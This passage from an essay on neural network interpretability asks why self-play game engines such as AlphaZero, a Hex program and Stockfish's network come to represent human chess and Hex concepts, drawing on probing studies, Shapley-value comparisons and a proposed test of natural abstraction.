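This average depends on the rules and on who plays the games. Suppose a player who is a rook ahead wins 98% and loses 1% of games between engines, but wins 80% and loses 15% of games between beginners. The best forecasts are 0.97 and 0.65. A network trained on either set of games would learn that an extra rook is good, but how good would depend on the set. The usefulness explanation therefore fits AlphaZero's near-textbook piece values well, and it also allows a concept's weight to depend on the training games.

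Material may be useful even before a learner can play sensibly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained two self-play networks, one on a 4×5 chess board and the other on a 6×6 board. The network on the smaller board learned to represent a material advantage first, a possible capture of the queen soon afterwards, after about 30 rounds of training, and possible checkmates after about 50. The researchers explain that early wins are mostly accidental, and that a player with more pieces controls more squares and so has more chances to win by accident.

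Hex is a better test of the explanation because some of its concepts are useful to people without being necessary for winning. One of the simplest concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. Either cell would connect the pieces, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. A dead cell, by contrast, cannot affect the result no matter who fills it, so people who recognise one can leave it out of their calculations.

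*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* reports that an AlphaZero program trained on Hex had learned to use bridges and similar patterns to win by the end of training. But it still wasted moves in 25% of the tests with dead cells or with closely related cells that players should also leave empty. Probes also recovered these concepts less accurately than the others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the move doesn't change who wins. The usefulness explanation predicts this, but dead cells may also just be harder to learn. Researchers could test this with positions where a wasted move loses the game. If the program avoids dead cells there, it can recognise them but ignores them when a wasted move wouldn't change the result.

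The search also began to pass the tests for useful patterns before the network's policy did, and play generally began to improve before probe accuracy did. This suggests that the search finds a pattern by calculating which moves win, and the network then learns it from the search.

One result from the small chess boards is harder to explain by a concept's usefulness. Being in check sharply limits a player's legal moves, so Hammersborg and Strümke expected both networks to represent it. The 4×5 network did so only weakly, although it appeared to have learned optimal play. The researchers had built the full game tree and found that the 4×5 game is a draw with best play, and the network drew almost all its games against itself. The 6×6 network represented check more strongly, which the researchers attribute to the two boards' different ratios of legal to illegal moves. But the 6×6 network also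 had twice as many filters per layer, connections that skip layers, and more training, so the cause remains uncertain.

### What self-play inherits from people

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the ambition to build superhuman programs "with no human input". The technical paper is more precise and lists the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero does use. As with AlphaZero, this includes the rules and an input that matches the grid of the board. The developers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, and they took the network's architecture from image recognition.

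A network can learn human concepts without a human-designed grid. The Hex network receives the board as a flat list of cells, and nothing in its design specifies which cells are neighbours, yet it learned the bridge and other human patterns. It also learned the board's geometry from its own games. In the first layer, each cell has its own list of weights, and Lovering and colleagues measured how similar these lists were by their dot products. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were almost always true neighbours on the board.

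Karvonen's networks are further evidence against this part of the inheritance explanation, since they recover the board from text that contains no grid. A human-designed encoding may make concepts easier or faster to learn, but networks can learn at least some of them without one.

The influence of the rules is harder to exclude. People created chess, and over the centuries they may have favoured rules that suited human ways of thinking. A game whose rules are easy for people to describe may also have strategies that are easy to describe. To test this, researchers could randomly generate the rules of many games, train self-play networks on them, and ask people who had learned the same games independently to name the important features. If the networks and the people agreed less than they do in chess, human-made rules would be part of the reason for the shared concepts. If they agreed just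 as much, usefulness or natural abstraction would be a better explanation.

### Do human concepts appear only in human positions?

Most probes of AlphaZero and Leela used positions from human games, but the studies of Hex and small-board chess did not. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing a pattern at different locations and adding random pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random. As a further control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. For most concepts, probes were clearly more accurate on the original boards than on the rearranged boards.

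No large collection of human games exists for the small chess boards, so Hammersborg and Strümke used positions from games between different versions of their own networks. They added random variation to the moves and collected 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without it. The probes still detected material advantage, possible checkmates and possible queen captures.

On the 6×6 board, material advantage and possible checkmates do not count as learned concepts because both were already detectable before the network had learned much. The researchers suggest that the network's size and skip connections would let it preserve this information even without training. The 4×5 results are more convincing because the scores clearly rise during training.

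Human positions are therefore not necessary for finding human concepts, at least fairly simple ones. The other half of the selective-search explanation is stronger. Researchers chose every concept in these studies from the human vocabulary, so the results can't show how much of what a network represents lies outside that vocabulary. In MAIA-3, most features with a written description were interpretable, but only about a third of those matched an established chess idea, even though the network had learned from human games. Selective search can thus explain why the overlap between human and machine concepts looks so large in probing studies, but not why the scores rise during training or exceed those of the controls.

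### Stockfish's network learned from engine evaluations

Stockfish's neural network did not learn from human games the way Maia did, but human knowledge entered its training indirectly. The developers trained the first released version on evaluations of millions of positions from Stockfish's own search, which still used the hand-written evaluation. The project later added data from Leela to its training sets, and Pálsson and Björnsson took the positions for *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* from one of those sets. The network's input also reflects human choices, since *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes it as tens of thousands of human-picked features.

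Other things being equal, the network favours the bishop pair, connected rooks and control of an open file, which chess books also recommend. It may have learned to value these features from evaluations that already counted them as advantages, so this agreement with human concepts is weak evidence that networks discover them independently.

Disagreements are more informative. Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to compare how much each classical concept contributes to the network's evaluation and to the hand-written one. A larger Shapley value means a larger contribution to r².

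| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames where an advantage is hard to convert, such as those where each side has one bishop and the two move on opposite colours. A probe for this concept is more than four times as accurate after the network's first hidden layer as it is on the input. For space, which hardly contributes to the evaluation, accuracy barely rises. This pattern fits the usefulness explanation, since accuracy rises more for the concept that matters for the result.

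The network also learned to assess king safety differently from the classical formula, although that formula had probably influenced its early training data. A search can correct many errors in the evaluation it uses, because it checks whether an attack succeeds within the next few moves. A network trained on the search's results can learn those corrections.

Some of what the network learned lies outside the classical concepts, but it's unclear how much. The contributions of all 13 concepts add up to about 0.75, which would normally mean that together they explain about 75% of the variation. But Pálsson and Björnsson report elsewhere in the paper that a linear combination explains less than half. At least a quarter is unexplained either way, and some of that may be the same concepts combined in a non-linear way.

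### Testing natural abstraction

The Go and chess results only partly fit the natural abstraction hypothesis. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human Go ideas, including territory, influence and the life and death of groups. But ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, and AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Lovering and colleagues cite a finding that ELF OpenGo only partially mastered them. People can easily follow a ladder along a diagonal, while a convolutional network has to pass the information from point to point. How easily a learner finds even a useful abstraction therefore seems to depend on the learner's design.

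This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because different learners could still eventually settle on the same summaries. But it's hard to say what would refute it. If a network trained on random chess games had no representation of king safety, a defender could reply that king safety hardly affects the outcome of random games and so isn't a natural summary of them. Natural summaries would then depend on the games, and the hypothesis would make very similar predictions to the usefulness explanation.

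Features without human names would provide a clearer test. Researchers could run the same positions through a self-play network A and a human-imitation network B, and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other:

z_B ≈ W z_A + b

They would then remove the part of z_B that can be read by probes for known human concepts, and test how well the map predicts the rest. For comparison, they would fit the same map from the raw input and from an untrained network. A second human-imitation network, trained from a different random start, would show how much similarity to expect when the source of the games is the same. If the self-play network predicted the remainder almost as well as this second network did, the two sources of games would have led to many of the same unnamed features. The choice of which concepts to look for could not explain that result, since nobody would have chosen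 those features in advance.
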